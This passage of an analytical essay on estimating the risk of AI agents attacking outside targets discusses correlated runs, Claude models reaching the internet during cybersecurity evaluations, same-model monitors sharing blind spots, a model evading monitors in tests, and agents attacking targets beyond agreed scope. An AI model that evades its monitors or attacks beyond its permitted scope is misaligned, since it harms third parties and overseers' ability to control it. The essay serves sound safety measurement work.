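The incidents of 2026 show two ways in which runs can be linked. In AISI's case, one agent directly influenced later ones by leaving public messages and materials that they found and used. Anthropic found that four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations had a common cause. The same partner had built all the evaluations involved, and a misconfiguration gave the models internet access although they had been told in their instructions that they had none.

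Anthropic had used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incident as severe. Dividing 4 by 9.2 million gives a rate of one in 2.3 million, but multiplying that rate by a number of future runs would not give a reliable risk estimate. The rate would be far too low for another misconfigured evaluation and probably too high for a system without that fault.

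Linked failures also weaken safeguards in which one copy of a model monitors another. A monitor that misses 10% of harmful actions at random cuts the company's 20 successes to 2. But if the monitor is a copy of the same model and misses 90% of the harmful actions that the other copy classes as acceptable, 18 get through.

Repeated tests of the same scenario contain less information than their number suggests, for a similar reason. If researchers run each scenario *m* times and the results within a scenario have correlation *r*, then *n* runs are worth

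*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. AISI ran each scenario five times. With a correlation of 0.5, the 50 runs in its ten-scenario comparison would be worth about 17.

### What defenders of these estimates can reply

As with the terrorism formula, a defender can say that a rough estimate at least makes its assumptions visible. Brown and Cox objected that nobody had shown the terrorism formula to do better than random choice, but AI developers can answer such an objection with data. Large attacks are rare, but a company that logs 100,000 runs a year can predict how many runs its monitors will flag next month and then count them.

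Developers can also measure propensity on real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Using real tasks largely answers the objection that test prompts are artificial, at least for coding at OpenAI. The sample is also large enough to be useful. If 54,000 representative runs produced no harmful attempts, the propensity would be at most about 0.00006, or roughly one success a year for the company in the example.

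But a flag count includes only the actions the monitor catches. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade monitors in tests, largely when researchers instructed it to. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the old model's harmful actions and 60% of the new one's. If it flags 90 actions by the old model and 45 by the new, the true numbers are 100 and 75, so harmful actions fell by only a quarter while flags fell by half. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

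Defenders can limit themselves to comparing models, since an error that affects two models equally cancels out when one rate is divided by the other. This works only if the error is equal, and the opposite rankings of Sol and Astra show that assuming this is risky.

A company can make some decisions without estimating a rate. Souly and colleagues argue that attacking targets outside the agreed scope is a failure to follow instructions, whether or not the model thinks it is in a simulation. If an agent has done this even a few times, a company has good reason to restrict the agent's internet access before calculating the expected number of attacks.

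### Counting attempts and successes separately

The simplest way to separate the two terms is to record how far each run gets. AISI did this by sorting runs into stages, from researching an outside target to delivering the code. The table shows how counts of runs at each stage could be used, with invented numbers for 1,000 runs in which an attack is possible.

| Stage | Runs that reach it | Share of the previous stage |
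|---|---|---|
| The model starts an attack | 50 | 5% |
| It delivers malicious code | 20 | 40% |
| The maintainer accepts the code | 2 | 10% |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.002, which matches the 2 runs in 1,000. If the next model is just as likely to start an attack but twice as likely to succeed, the analyst can change the 40% to 80% and keep the other shares the same. Researchers should decide what counts as starting an attack before seeing the results. Counting a plan that the model writes down and then drops would raise the propensity and lower the success rate.

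Researchers can also run the same scenario with and without an instruction to attack. The runs without the instruction show how often the model tries, and those with it show how often it succeeds. AISI instructed the models to attack in its defended-network test, and both Astra models succeeded in every run they finished. A success rate of 1 would still be too high an estimate for attacks on most well-defended companies, because nobody was watching the simulated network for intruders and a fault in it gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

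A model's success rate when instructed to act can also underestimate its success rate when it acts on its own. It may act without instructions only when it sees an easy opportunity, just as the group attacked the port only when it had someone inside.

Once the company has separated the terms, it should calculate them for each kind of work, because propensity and success may both be higher in the same kinds.

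| Kind of work | Runs | Propensity | Success rate | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine coding | 99,000 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Hard tasks with internet access | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 16 |

The total is 16.5 expected successes. Averaging propensity and success over all 100,000 runs before multiplying would give only 4.6, because that leaves out the covariance between them. Hard tasks with internet access make up 1% of the runs and 97% of the expected successes. Even if the true propensity for those tasks were 0.02 instead of 0.08, they would still account for about 4 of the 4.5 expected successes, so the company should restrict or monitor them first.
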